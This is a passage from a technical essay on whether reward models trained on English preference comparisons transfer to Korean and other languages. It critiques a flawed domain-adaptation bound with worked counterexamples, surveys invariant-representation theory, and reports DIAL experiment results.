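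Theorem 1 would contradict the impossibility result of Ben-David, Luu and colleagues. A reward model's errors on the two groups of Korean readers with opposite preferences still add up to 1 under this measure, because σ(z) + σ(−z) = 1. But Theorem 1 gives both groups the same upper limit. With a source error of 0.1 and a distance term of 0.1, each error would have to be at most 0.2, so the two could add up to at most 0.4.

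In their discussion of limitations, Wu and Choudhury warn of a failure that their theorem would rule out. A reward model might align the representations and do well on the source without learning anything that transfers. In their example, the task is to find the odd one out. If the odd item is a vegetable among fruits in the source and a fruit among vegetables in the target, the model could learn the rule "not fruit", which is right in the source but wrong in the target.

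### Where the proof goes wrong

For two answers y and y′ to the same prompt, the proof defines g(y, y′) = σ(r(y) − r(y′)). If r changes slowly as an answer's representation moves, so does g. Wu and Choudhury write the error as an average of g over pairs. They then rewrite it as an average over single answers of

h(y) = the average of g(y, y′) over the partners y′ of y.

They argue that h is Lipschitz with constant 2K · ¼. By duality, the classical theorem behind the Wasserstein bound, the average of h would then change by at most 2K · ¼ · W₁.

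Duality compares the averages of one function in two domains, but h depends on which other answers an answer is paired with, so it has a source version h_S and a target version h_T. The difference in error is the average of h_T over target answers minus the average of h_S over source answers. This difference can be large even when the answers have identical distributions in both domains and W₁ is 0.

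The proof also drops the distinction between winning and losing answers. The error takes the loser as the first argument of g and the winner as the second, but h takes any answer. If y ranges over both winners and losers, each pair contributes one σ(z) and one σ(−z). These sum to 1, so the average of h is ½ for every reward model in every language, however good the model is.

### A counterexample with four answers

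A small counterexample, worked out here, has four answers to one prompt. Answer a is accurate and long, b is accurate and short, c is inaccurate and long, and d is inaccurate and short. Readers care about accuracy first and prefer the longer of two equally accurate answers, so they rank the answers a, b, c, d in both source and target.

The source data consist of equal numbers of the pairs (a, b) and (c, d). The answers in each pair are equally accurate, so the longer one always wins. A reward model trained on these pairs could learn to score answers by length alone, giving 1 to the long answers a and c and 0 to the short answers b and d. The target data consist of the pairs (a, d) and (b, c).

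| Pair | Data | Readers prefer | Learned scores | Correct? | σ(loser − winner) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, b | source | a | 1, 0 | yes | 0.269 |
| c, d | source | c | 1, 0 | yes | 0.269 |
| a, d | target | a | 1, 0 | yes | 0.269 |
| b, c | target | b | 0, 1 | no | 0.731 |

Each answer makes up a quarter of the source and a quarter of the target, so the Wasserstein distance between single answers is zero. Under Theorem 1, the target error should then be at most the source error of 0.269. But the actual target error is (0.269 + 0.731) / 2 = 0.5, and pairwise accuracy falls from 100 per cent on the source to 50 per cent on the target.

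More source data would not necessarily correct the model. Suppose readers choose at random according to the Bradley–Terry formula, with true scores of 3, 2, 1 and 0 for a, b, c and d. The true and learned score differences are both 1 in each source pair, so the reward model already predicts the source choices as well as any model can. No source pair compares an accurate answer with an inaccurate one, so the source data do not determine how much accuracy is worth.

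For the same reason, the order c, d, a, b fits the source pairs just as well as the true order, but ranks both target pairs wrongly. The source labels and the distribution of single answers give no basis for choosing between the two orders.

### Two bounds that hold

Theorem 1 can be repaired by measuring the distance between ordered pairs, with the loser first and the winner second. The term σ(r(loser) − r(winner)) is then one fixed function of the ordered pair, so duality applies. If the distance between two ordered pairs is the distance between their losers plus the distance between their winners, this function is K/4-Lipschitz, and

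ε_T(r) ≤ ε_S(r) + (K/4) · W₁(ordered pairs).

The bound has no λ because the order of each pair shows which answer readers prefer. In the four-answer example, if any two different answers are a distance of 1 apart, then K = 1. Turning the source's ordered pairs into the target's takes 1.5 changes per pair on average, so the bound is 0.269 + 0.375 = 0.644, which is above the true error of 0.5.

The drawback is that ordering the target pairs requires someone to label them. *CleanRM* (2026), a method for training reward models on noisy feedback, also needs labels for its joint comparison. It uses a few clean labels to align the joint distribution of inputs and rewards. The paper proves that if the distance between the estimated and true joint distributions is zero, the rewards also have the same distribution given each input. Matching only the distribution of inputs would not guarantee this.

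Without target labels, a developer can still measure the distance between unordered pairs, but then λ has to return. The Wasserstein bound for two-way classification applies directly here. Put the two answers of each pair in random order and let the model output the probability that the first one wins. This output is K/4-Lipschitz, so

ε_T(r) ≤ ε_S(r) + 2K · ¼ · W₁(unordered pairs) + λ,

where λ is the joint error over all K-Lipschitz reward models. The formula is the same as in Theorem 1 except that it compares pairs in place of single answers and adds λ. For pairs, the distance term is also at least sixteen times smaller than the one in Theorem 4.7, and the representation need not be invertible.

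The unordered bound holds in the four-answer example but is useless, because it is above 1.3 and an error can't exceed 1. The distance between the pairs is 1, which contributes 0.5 to the bound. With K = 1, no reward model can separate two answers by more than one point, so every model's error is at least 0.269 in each domain and λ is at least 0.54.

The original bound, which counts wrong verdicts and uses the divergence D, can be sharper. If the class contains only the learned model and one with the true order, the two models agree on every source pair and differ on half the target pairs. Then D is 0.5, λ is 0, and the bound equals the true error of 50 per cent. If the class contains every scoring of the four answers, it includes the orders a, b, c, d and c, d, a, b. These orders agree on every source pair and disagree on every target pair, so D is 1 and the bound guarantees nothing.

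### When single answers are enough

In their proof, Wu and Choudhury draw an answer's partner from a distribution that depends only on the prompt. If the two answers in a pair really are independent samples from one language model, the four-answer counterexample cannot arise. For a single prompt, the distribution of answers then determines the distribution of pairs, and the distance between pairs is exactly twice the distance between answers. The unordered bound becomes

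ε_T(r) ≤ ε_S(r) + K · W₁(answers) + λ.

This nearly restores Theorem 1, but λ is still necessary because the two groups of Korean readers with opposite preferences could be judging independent samples. When the data contain many prompts, the answers to each source prompt must also match those to a corresponding target prompt, because the pooled answers could have the same distribution while the distributions of pairs differ.

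Single answers are also enough for a guarantee about scores, since the error in a score belongs to one answer and doesn't depend on its partner. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, study what happens when a language model in training starts to write answers unlike those its reward model learned from. They assume a true score between 0 and 1 for every answer and show that the average learned score differs from the average true score by at most

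C · √L, with C = √(1 + χ²).

L is the mean squared score error on the training distribution. The χ² divergence grows as the new answers concentrate on kinds of text that were rare in training.

Suppose 10% of the training answers and 50% of the new answers are Korean, and the distribution of answers within each language stays the same. Then C is about 1.7. If the typical score error (√L) is 0.1, the average learned score is off by at most 0.17. If only one training answer in a thousand is Korean, C rises to about 16 and the limit to 1.6, which is too large to constrain scores between 0 and 1. With no Korean training answers, C is infinite. Tang and colleagues explicitly require the training distribution to cover everything in the new one.

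A bound on the error of individual scores also gives a bound for pairs. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) bounds the expected pairwise error by the mean squared error of the individual scores. Since the slope of σ is at most ¼, the predicted preference probability is wrong on average by at most half the typical score error. The argument of Tang and colleagues also applies to the average absolute error, so combining the two results bounds the error on target pairs by ½ · C · √L, with no λ.

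This doesn't automatically give a developer a guarantee, because L is difficult to know, and Tang and colleagues point out that it usually can't be determined from pairwise labels. In the four-answer example, the learned scores are 1, 0, 1, 0 and the true ones are 3, 2, 1, 0. Adding 1 to every learned score brings them as close as a constant shift can, but each is still wrong by 1. This error is equally large in source and target, so it transfers exactly as expected from the theory. But the errors cancel on the source pairs, so the reward model looks perfect there.

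### Other bounds for preference data

Besides the paper by Tang and colleagues, several papers from 2025 and 2026 analyse reward models or preference training under a change of data. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) reweights the training pairs to resemble pairs from the current language model. The ratio for each answer is its probability under the current model divided by its probability under the old one. The method assumes that the answers are independent, so the weight of a pair is the product of its two ratios. The prompts and readers' preferences are the same before and after, so they cancel out.

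Their bound limits the difference in loss between the reweighted reward model and the best one in its class. With N comparisons, it is

4W · ℜ_N + W · C_l · √((2/N) ln(2/δ)),

where W is the largest weight, ℜ_N is the Rademacher complexity of the model class, C_l is the largest possible loss and δ is the allowed chance of failure. If no answer has become more than ten times as probable, W can be as high as 100. For 100,000 comparisons, a maximum loss of 1 and 95 per cent confidence, the second term alone is then 0.86. A reward model that gives every answer the same score has a loss of only 0.69.

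Ackermann and colleagues observe that language models give every text some probability, so the weights always exist. For a shift between English and Korean, the weights would be extremely large, and the prompt terms would no longer cancel.

In *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović (2025) train the reward model to minimise its worst loss over all target distributions of prompt, winner and loser within a total variation distance ρ of the training data. Their approach resembles the ordered-pair bound because it compares winners and losers in order. For rewards that are linear in a fixed set of features, they prove that the training procedure comes close to the smallest possible worst-case loss. In experiments with new English tasks, the method raised average accuracy, most clearly on reasoning.

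In practice, Mandal and colleagues implement this by giving more weight to the hardest pairs in each batch, but reweighting English pairs cannot produce Korean ones. To cover raw Korean text, ρ would also have to be close to 1, and the worst-case distribution could then put almost all its weight on the pairs the model handles worst.

*TPO* (Jian and Yang, 2026) separates changes in the mix of user groups, in the prompts and in readers' preferences, and protects against the worst combination of the three. It trains an implicit reward model through direct preference optimization, which fits the language model to the comparisons without a separate reward model. It keeps the distribution of answer pairs for each prompt fixed, on the grounds that a preference dataset has fixed pairs. It therefore doesn't protect against a change in the answer pairs, which causes the failure in the four-answer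 example.

Jian and Yang prove that the distance between the trained parameters and the best robust ones shrinks at a rate of about n^(−1/4), where n is the size of the smallest group. If the groups are languages, halving the bound on this distance takes about sixteen times as many comparisons in the language with the fewest. The result does not bound accuracy.

Some guarantees directly cover pairwise errors when the data do not shift. *VRM* (2026) uses the PAC-Bayes method to bound the share of pairs that a reward model ranks wrongly. This method limits the gap between training error and error on new data by how far training has moved the model from a prior chosen before training. The bound assumes that the new pairs come from the same distribution as the training pairs. Sun proves a convergence rate for Bradley–Terry reward models, which also describes how learning improves with more data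 when the language does not change.

*Meta-Learning Preferences for Multilingual LLM Alignment* (2026) does address new languages. In its theory, a model that first learns from preferences in other languages needs fewer adaptation steps, by a logarithmic factor, than one that adapts to the target language alone. The predicted benefit is larger for languages in which the original model is weak, which matches the paper's experiments. The result assumes unlimited data and still requires preference comparisons in the target language. It bounds the number of adaptation steps but doesn't establish how often a reward model trained only on English would rank Korean answers correctly.

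## Do identical representations across languages guarantee transfer?

Any bound that a developer could apply to unlabelled Korean text contains a distance between English and Korean inputs, plus λ or a term that replaces it. The developer can reduce this distance by changing the representation. If the representations of English and Korean answers have the same distribution, the distance is zero on any measure, and the bound becomes ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + λ. Much of the research on domain adaptation is about learning such invariant representations. They do not guarantee transfer, because the change that removes the distance can raise λ.

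### The case for invariance

The standard method, which Xian and colleagues applied to search, trains the encoder (the part of the model that computes representations) until a discriminator can no longer distinguish source from target. At the same time, the model learns to predict the source labels. The method requires no target labels.

Matching representations across domains often works. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath, 2019) cites results on a test in which models trained on plain handwritten digits must read digits laid over colour photographs. The two sets of images do not overlap. Models trained only on plain digits read more than 55 per cent of the new ones correctly. Adding unlabelled examples of the new images raised this above 80 per cent, while models trained on labelled ones exceeded 95 per cent. *Prominent Roles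 of Conditionally Invariant Components in Domain Adaptation* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) notes that many practitioners prefer matching to more cautious methods because it can do better when it succeeds. English and Korean text also hardly overlap, so it is reasonable to hope that matching would help there too.

"Identical representations" can mean two things. In the strict sense, every Korean answer has the same representation as its English translation. In the weaker sense, the Korean representations have the same distribution as the English ones. Without parallel data, training can enforce only the weaker property, which is what "invariant representation" refers to in the theory.

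### A counterexample on a line

Zhao and colleagues show how the weaker property can fail. Their source inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 0, with the label 1 above −½ and 0 below. Their target inputs are spread evenly between 1 and 2, with the label 1 below 3/2 and 0 above. A model that outputs 1 between −½ and 3/2, and 0 elsewhere, labels every source and target input correctly. If the class consists of all models that output 1 on an interval and 0 elsewhere, λ is 0.

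The encoder adds 1 to every source input and subtracts 1 from every target input. Both domains now lie evenly between 0 and 1, so their distributions are identical. But the label 1 belongs to the upper half in the source and to the lower half in the target. Whatever a model outputs at a given point, it is right in one domain and wrong in the other. So for every model h,

ε_S(h) + ε_T(h) = 1,

and λ is 1. A model with a source error of 3 per cent has a target error of 97 per cent, and any further improvement on the source makes the target worse.

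The bound of Ben-David and colleagues still holds. Before the encoding, λ is 0 and D is 1, because two intervals can disagree on every source input and on no target input. After the encoding, D is 0 and λ is 1. The sum is 1 in both cases, but only D can be estimated from unlabelled data.

Johansson and colleagues prove that encoding cannot raise D or lower λ, because fixing an encoder leaves a smaller class of models. In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) object that work on matching often treats λ as a constant and ignores it, although λ depends on the representation.

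The same failure can occur even when the labelling rule never changes and a perfect invariant representation exists, so it is not limited to encoders that seem contrived, like the one on the line, which places opposite labels on top of each other. In an example by Johansson and colleagues, each input has two features and the label depends only on the second. The features always have opposite signs in the source and the same sign in the target, but each feature taken alone has the same distribution in both domains. An encoder that keeps only the second feature allows perfect prediction in both domains. An encoder that keeps only the first also allows perfect prediction in the source, but the resulting model is wrong on every target input.

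For a reward model, the first feature might be the use of bullet points and the second accuracy. Suppose the accurate answers are the ones without bullet points in the English data and the ones with them in the Korean data. A reward model could then score perfectly in English by penalising bullet points. Both encoders match the two languages perfectly and allow zero English error, so the training objective does not favour the right one. Wu and colleagues call a feature like bullet points here label-flipping, because its correlation with the label changes sign between source and target. They add that there is currently no practical way to check whether matching has found the truly invariant features.

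### The same failure in a reward model

The counterexample on the line concerns single inputs, but a version for answer pairs is easy to construct. Suppose every prompt has one good and one bad answer, and an encoder assigns them these representations:

| Answer | English | Korean |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 1 | 0 |
| Bad | 0 | 1 |

The encoder has placed good English answers with bad Korean ones. Let the score equal the representation, which is the best choice for English.

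Half the answers in each language have the representation 1, so the distributions of single answers match exactly. In random order, half the pairs in each language are (1, 0) and half are (0, 1), so the distributions of pairs match too. Yet pairwise accuracy is 100 per cent in English and 0 per cent in Korean. Checking pair-level alignment would have revealed the problem in the four-answer counterexample, where the two datasets paired the same answers differently, but it does not reveal the problem here.

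The two languages do differ once each pair is ordered with the loser first. Every English pair is then (0, 1) and every Korean pair is (1, 0), a distance of 2. The ordered-pair bound allows a Korean error of up to 0.269 + ¼ × 2 = 0.769, and the actual error on that measure is 0.731. But ordering the Korean pairs requires Korean labels.

A complete reversal is an extreme case. If the encoder swapped good and bad Korean answers only for etiquette questions, and these made up a tenth of the prompts, the distributions would still match and Korean accuracy would be 90 per cent. A language model that has read a lot of text in both languages probably starts much closer to the correct match than to the reversed one. This would be a reason to expect transfer, but that expectation would rest on the earlier training, because the matching objective has the same value for both encoders.

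### When the share of good answers differs

Label shift causes a different problem, which affects even a well-behaved encoder. For example, a model might classify single answers as good or bad when half the English answers are good but only a fifth of the Korean ones are. If the representations have the same distribution in both languages, the model must label the same share of answers as good in each, so it must make mistakes in at least one.

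Theorem 4.3 of Zhao and colleagues turns this into a lower bound. It uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares two distributions P and Q with their average M:

JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M), where KL(P ‖ M) = Σ P log₂(P/M).

This divergence lies between 0 and 1, and its square root, d, satisfies the triangle inequality. Y denotes the true labels, Ŷ the model's labels and Z the representations.

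The model computes Ŷ from Z alone, and such a computation can't move two distributions further apart:

d(Ŷ_S, Ŷ_T) ≤ d(Z_S, Z_T).

The triangle inequality connects the true labels in the two domains through the predicted ones:

d(Y_S, Y_T) ≤ d(Y_S, Ŷ_S) + d(Ŷ_S, Ŷ_T) + d(Ŷ_T, Y_T).

A model that makes few errors predicts each label about as often as it occurs. More exactly, d(Y, Ŷ) ≤ √ε in each domain. Substituting gives

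√ε_S + √ε_T ≥ d(Y_S, Y_T) − d(Z_S, Z_T).

Since (√a + √b)² is never more than 2(a + b), squaring both sides gives the theorem:

ε_S + ε_T ≥ ½ (d(Y_S, Y_T) − d(Z_S, Z_T))²,

as long as the labels are at least as far apart as the representations. For shares of 50 and 20 per cent, the divergence between the labels is 0.073. With perfectly matched representations, the two errors must therefore sum to at least 0.037.

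A simpler argument, based on total variation distance, gives a much larger lower bound on the sum of the errors. Let p be the share of answers that the model classifies as good, which is the same in both languages. The English error is at least |0.5 − p| and the Korean error at least |0.2 − p|, so they sum to at least 0.30. *Domain Adaptation with Asymmetrically-Relaxed Distribution Alignment* proves this for a model with no English error, whose Korean accuracy could then be at most 70 per cent. When the representations match exactly, the simpler bound is always at least twice that of Theorem 4.3, because the Jensen–Shannon divergence never exceeds the total variation distance. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their bound isn't tight. It is zero for their one-dimensional example, where the errors sum to 1.

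The limit shows up in experiments. The same paper on relaxed alignment used artificial data with 50 per cent positive labels in the source and 90 per cent in the target. With those proportions, a model that matches the two domains exactly and makes no source errors can reach at most 60 per cent accuracy on the target. The standard matching method reached 59.1 per cent, while training on the source without matching reached 89.4 per cent. When Zhao and colleagues trained models to transfer between collections of handwritten digits, target accuracy rose for fewer than ten iterations and then gradually fell, while source accuracy kept rising.

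Johansson and colleagues obtained a similar decline by removing some digits from the target data. They then kept the encoder and refitted only the final classifier on target labels, which raised accuracy almost to that of a model trained entirely on target labels. The encoder had therefore kept most of the information needed to tell the digits apart, and the decline came mainly from applying the source classifier to the encoder's output.

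### Why the limit does not apply to pairwise accuracy

Randomly ordered pairs have the same label proportions in every language, even if far fewer of the Korean answers are good. So d(Y_S, Y_T) is zero, and neither argument gives a positive lower bound.

Perfect matching and perfect ranking can coexist. Suppose the quality of English answers is uniformly distributed between 0 and 10, and that of Korean answers between 0 and 6.25. If an answer is good when its quality is above 5, half the English answers and a fifth of the Korean ones are good. An encoder that multiplies Korean quality by 1.6 makes the two distributions identical. It also preserves the order of any two Korean answers, so pairwise accuracy is 100 per cent in both languages.

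The absolute scores are wrong, however. A Korean answer of quality 4 gets a score of 6.4, so it passes a cut-off of 5 although it is bad. The same happens to every Korean answer with a quality between 3.125 and 5. These make up 30 per cent of Korean answers, which is exactly the error that the total-variation argument requires. The Korean answer of quality 4 would also score higher than an English answer of quality 6. In reinforcement learning, multiplying the Korean scores by 1.6 has the same effect as dividing the penalty for moving away from the original model by 1.6, so training would optimize Korean answers more strongly than the developer intended.

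The encoder could also match the distributions in reverse order, by giving a Korean answer of quality q the score 10 − 1.6q. These scores are also spread evenly between 0 and 10, but they rank every Korean pair wrongly. So the encoder can match the score distributions without ranking answers correctly, and a difference in the share of good answers doesn't limit pairwise accuracy.

### An impossibility theorem for translation

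A similar argument applies directly to languages. Zhao, Hu and Risteski (2020), in *On Learning Language-Invariant Representations for Universal Machine Translation*, consider a system that encodes sentences from two source languages into a shared space and decodes them into a third. They assume that a perfect translator exists and that data and computing power are unlimited. If the distributions of representations from the two source languages are within a total variation distance ε of each other, then

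Err₀ + Err₁ ≥ TV(target sentences in corpus 0, target sentences in corpus 1) − ε,

where each error is the share of sentences whose translation differs from the correct one.

The proof is similar to that of the lower bound under label shift. A decoder that receives nearly the same distribution of representations from both languages must produce nearly the same distribution of translations. If the correct translations have different distributions in the two corpora, some of the output must be wrong. Suppose a Nepali–English corpus contains only news, while a French–English corpus contains 40 per cent news of the same kind and 60 per cent other text. The total variation distance between the distributions of correct translations is then 0.6, so a system with perfect invariance must mistranslate at least 30 per cent of the sentences from one of the two languages.

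The theorem extends to many languages and holds even if each has its own encoder. Its standard for accuracy is harsh, since any wording other than the single correct one counts as an error. The obstacle also comes more from differences in subject matter than from differences in language, since two corpora with the same English side would give a lower bound of zero however different their source languages are.

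Zhao, Hu and Risteski describe two ways around the theorem. The first is to give the decoder the original sentence as well as the invariant representation. A generative reward model can work this way, because it can attend to the original answers while generating its verdict. A classifier reward model can't, because it computes the score from the representation alone.

The second way is to assume that languages share more structure. In this model, nature first draws a meaning from a distribution common to all languages, and each language then turns the meaning into a sentence by its own invertible function. The correct English translations now have the same distribution in every corpus, so the lower bound is zero. The system also doesn't need a parallel corpus for every pair of languages, as long as a chain of corpora connects them. For example, 24 languages form 276 pairs but need only 23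 corpora. The translation error between two languages without a common corpus is at most 2ρ² times the sum of the training errors along the chain, where ρ limits how steeply the encoders and decoders can change. Short chains, such as those through a common hub language, therefore give better guarantees.

Chatbot data probably don't meet these assumptions. Korean and American users probably don't ask about the same things in the same proportions. Korean verb endings mark social rank, which an English sentence may leave unspecified, so several Korean sentences can correspond to one English sentence, and no invertible function connects them. The paper extends its result to sentences that are partly random given the meaning, but even then, a shared meaning determines only how to translate an answer. Korean readers may still like the answer less than American readers do.

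### Matching good answers with good answers

A natural response to the lower bound is to match representations separately for each label. Representations of good Korean answers should have the same distribution as those of good English answers, and likewise for bad answers. Tachet des Combes, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift*, call this condition generalized label shift. Ordinary label shift requires the same of the raw inputs, which English and Korean text cannot satisfy. The generalized condition is compatible with a perfect classifier even when the share of good answers differs between languages.

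If it holds, a classifier misjudges good answers at the same rate in both languages, and the same is true of bad answers. Suppose it is wrong on 10 per cent of good answers and 20 per cent of bad ones. Its overall error rate is then 15 per cent in English, where half the answers are good, and 18 per cent in Korean, where a fifth are. Tachet des Combes and colleagues prove that the sum of the two overall error rates is at most twice the larger of the error rates on good and bad answers. In this example, that limit is 40 per cent.

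Their method estimates the share of Korean answers that are good, instead of requiring it in advance. In the example, the classifier would call 34 per cent of unlabelled Korean answers good. If s is the true share, then 0.9s + 0.2(1 − s) = 0.34, so s is 0.2. The developer gives good English answers a weight of 0.4 and bad ones a weight of 1.6, then matches the Korean representations to the reweighted English ones.

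However, the calculation assumes the condition it is meant to help achieve. If the encoder had placed good Korean answers with bad English ones, the classifier would call 76 per cent of Korean answers good, and the same equation would put the share of good answers at 80 per cent. The reweighted English representations would match the Korean ones perfectly, but the classifier would misjudge 88 per cent of the Korean answers. Tachet des Combes and colleagues prove that reweighted matching is sufficient if the representations form one separate region per label and each answer lies in the region of its own label, in both languages. Checking this condition for Korean requires Korean labels.

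*When Invariant Representation Learning Meets Label Shift* (Luo and Ren, 2024) proves that a developer cannot match both the overall distributions and the distributions within each label if the label shares differ and the representation still distinguishes the labels. In the example, the ratio of good to bad answers is one to one in the English data and one to four in the Korean data, so the overall distributions differ even if the distributions within each label are identical. An encoder alone also cannot make the joint distributions of representations and labels equal, because it doesn't change how many answers are good. Combining matching within each label with reweighting does make them equal.

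When pairs are in random order, this conflict disappears because all the weights are 1. Generalized label shift then means that ordered pairs of representations, with the winner first, have the same distribution in English and Korean, so the ordered-pair distance is zero. Every model on top of the representation would have exactly the same pairwise accuracy in both languages. As before, verifying that the distributions match requires Korean labels.

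### Information lost in encoding

Covariate shift can hold for the text of answers but not for their representations. Suppose an encoder gives the same representation to accurate answers and to answers with one wrong date. Nine in ten of these answers are accurate in the English data, but only four in ten are in the Korean data. Even if readers agree about the quality of every answer, most answers with that representation are good in the English data and bad in the Korean data.

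Johansson and colleagues add a term to their bound for the error that arises this way. The term is zero if the encoder is invertible, meaning that no two inputs share a representation. But an invertible encoder can't make the languages coincide, because it gives every Korean text a different representation from every English one. Johansson and colleagues suggest penalising encoders that make the input hard to reconstruct, but the term still can't be observed without target labels.

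Full invariance also removes information about an answer's language, and preferences may depend on that. If the two drafts of the message to one's boss have the same representations in both languages, any model will be wrong for either American or Korean readers. If the two groups choose differently on 6 per cent of pairs with matching representations, the joint error is at least 0.06.

The rest of the bound by Johansson and colleagues requires English representations to occur wherever Korean ones do, but the two distributions needn't be equal. It reweights the English errors to match the Korean proportions. *Domain Adaptation with Asymmetrically-Relaxed Distribution Alignment* applies this idea in training by letting the target density be up to a chosen multiple of the source density. With 50 per cent good answers in English and 20 per cent in Korean, a factor of 1.6 is enough to allow a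 perfect classifier. On the artificial data where exact matching reached 59.1 per cent, all five relaxed versions exceeded 99 per cent once the factor was 5.

### Invariant prediction

Arjovsky and colleagues propose invariant risk minimization, which looks for a representation on which the same classifier is best in every environment, such as a country, a period or a language. They argue that matching the distributions of representations across environments is the wrong goal. These distributions may differ, as long as a given representation indicates the same label in every environment.

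Their main example has a cause X₁, an outcome Y equal to X₁ plus noise, and an effect X₂ equal to Y plus more noise. X₁ and the noise in Y have the same variance, which changes between environments. The best prediction of Y from X₁ is always X₁. The best prediction from X₂ is 0.67 × X₂ when the variance is 1 and 0.95 × X₂ when it is 10, so a rule learned from X₂ in one environment is wrong in the other. An encoder required to match distributions across environments would have to discard X₁ because its variance changes, even though X₁ is the reliable feature.

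The encoder that gives good English and bad Korean answers the same representation fails this criterion, because the best classifier on its output favors answers encoded as 1 in English and as 0 in Korean. Detecting this failure requires labels in both languages. A developer with comparisons in English, French and Hindi can look for features that predict preferences in the same way in all three, but has to assume that they also do so in Korean.

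Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026) report in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* that plain training on source data frequently beats such methods on realistic benchmarks. One reason they give is that the available source domains usually don't determine which features are invariant. The other is that a model restricted to invariant features may predict poorly in the target domain. For example, if American and Korean readers differ about formality, an invariant reward model has to ignore it, even though it matters to Korean readers.

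A few target labels help, mainly in choosing among several source-trained models. For linear regression, Kostin and colleagues prove that n target labels are enough to exploit the best of k candidates if its target error is at least about log(k)/n lower than the others', provided there is enough source data and the inputs don't shift too far. Halving this margin doubles the number of labels required, but may quadruple it with ordinary cross-validation. When the margin is much smaller than log(k)/n, no method can reliably do as well as the best candidate.

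Wu and colleagues use invariant features to check other models. They find features whose distribution within each label is the same across several labelled sources, and assume it is also the same in the target. A model built on these features is seldom the most accurate, but it can show that another model is inaccurate. If such a reward model has a Korean error of at most 10 per cent and disagrees with another reward model on 60 per cent of Korean pairs, the other must be wrong on at least 50 per cent. This check needs no Korean labels, but it relies on the 10 per cent bound, which the developer has inferred from other languages.

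### When invariance is enough

*Domain Adaptation with Asymmetrically-Relaxed Distribution Alignment* gives one set of sufficient conditions for transfer. It assumes that the target inputs form connected clusters, each with a single label, and that every cluster overlaps with the source. It also assumes that the encoder is continuous and leaves a gap between the two labels in the source, and that the target density never exceeds the source density by more than a fixed factor. Under these conditions, a classifier with no source error also has no target error, because a continuous encoder can't split a connected cluster across the gap, so the whole cluster lands on the same side as the part that overlaps with the source.

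Raw English and Korean text don't meet the overlap condition, and the paper names completely disjoint domains as a case it may not cover. The inputs could instead be the internal states of a multilingual language model, where the languages may already overlap. Every cluster of Korean answers would then have to overlap with English answers that have the same label. This is plausible for factual questions but less so for questions about etiquette.

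Identical representations in the strict sense give a more direct guarantee. If each Korean pair has the same representation as its English translation, the reward model ranks the answers the same way in both languages. It can then misrank the Korean pair only if it misranks the translation or if Korean and English-speaking readers prefer different answers. If it misranks 15 per cent of the translations and readers' preferences differ on 6 per cent of pairs, its accuracy on Korean is at least 79 per cent.

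The representations don't even have to be identical, because all that matters is whether the verdict survives translation. For every reward model,

Korean error ≤ error on the translations + share of verdicts that change in translation + share of pairs on which the readers differ.

If 5 per cent of the verdicts change, the guaranteed accuracy in the example falls from 79 to 74 per cent. A developer can measure the error on the translations with English-speaking annotators and count the changed verdicts without collecting any preferences. Measuring the share of pairs on which the readers differ still requires Korean readers' judgments.

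## What happened when reward models were trained to ignore language?

DIAL (Domain Invariant Alignment for Language) trains a reward model to rank English answers correctly while making its representations of English answers hard to distinguish from those of answers in another language, such as Korean. Wu and Choudhury justified DIAL with the bound on single answers, but the proof of that bound fails, so only their experiments support the method.

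### The algorithm

DIAL adds a reward head and a critic to an ordinary language model. Each turns the representation of a prompt and answer into one number. The reward head computes the score as a weighted sum, as in any classifier reward model. The critic is a small neural network that estimates the Wasserstein distance between the two languages, as Shen, Qu and colleagues proposed for classifiers.

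Each batch contains four labelled English examples and four unlabelled ones in the target language. Training repeats three steps:

1. The critic updates its estimate of this distance while the language model stays fixed.
2. The critic stays fixed, and the language model's weights change to make the estimate smaller.
3. The language model and the reward head learn to score the preferred English answer above the rejected one, with the usual Bradley–Terry loss.

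Step 2 alone could give every text the same representation, which would bring the distance to zero and make scoring impossible. Step 3 prevents this by keeping good and bad English answers apart, but neither step determines which Korean answers end up near the good English ones. The critic also receives one answer at a time, so DIAL performs item-level alignment. Xian and colleagues found that this kind of alignment lowered search quality on both biomedical collections in their tests.

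### Results in Korean, Thai and Chinese

For the cross-lingual test, Wu and Choudhury took questions and pairs of answers from three Reddit forums, on legal advice, science and simple explanations. Each forum supplied 13,000 to 20,000 training pairs and 1,000 test pairs. They translated all of this text into Korean, Thai and Chinese with NLLB, an open translation model. They trained the reward models from Gemma-2b, a small open model from Google, and averaged each result over three training runs.

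Average accuracy across the nine combinations of forum and language rose from 62.1 per cent with English training alone to 66.1 per cent with DIAL. The table shows the accuracy for each language in per cent, averaged over the forums.

| Training | Korean | Thai | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (Gemma-2b prompted to choose) | 57 | 56 | 55 |
| English comparisons | 61 | 63 | 63 |
| English comparisons, plus generating the preferred English answers | 61 | 61 | 60 |
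| English comparisons, plus next-word prediction on target text | 62 | 61 | 62 |
| DIAL | 66 | 66 | 66 |
| Labelled comparisons in the target language | 66 | 66 | 66 |
| Labelled comparisons in both languages | 67 | 69 | 68 |

Like DIAL, the model trained on next-word prediction read the unlabelled target text, but on average it did no better than the model trained only on English comparisons. This suggests that DIAL's gain came from the alignment and not just from more exposure to the language.

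The gains varied a lot. Accuracy on Korean legal advice rose from 60 to 68 per cent, while accuracy on Chinese explanations fell from 68 to 67. In the Chinese case, the English-trained model already equalled the one with target labels, so there was little to gain. With 1,000 test pairs, each accuracy figure has a margin of error of about three points, so the individual gains are imprecise, but eight of the nine combinations improved. Wu and Choudhury suggest that Chinese gained least because Gemma-2b had probably seen more of it before.

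Training with labels in the target language did not bring accuracy up to the English level either. When Wu and Choudhury trained the same base model on the original English posts from these forums, it ranked 73 per cent of the original test pairs correctly, compared with an average of 66 per cent with labelled translations. The translations may have lost some of what made an answer better, or Gemma-2b may read these languages less well. DIAL removed the loss from having no labels in the target language, but not this loss of about seven points.

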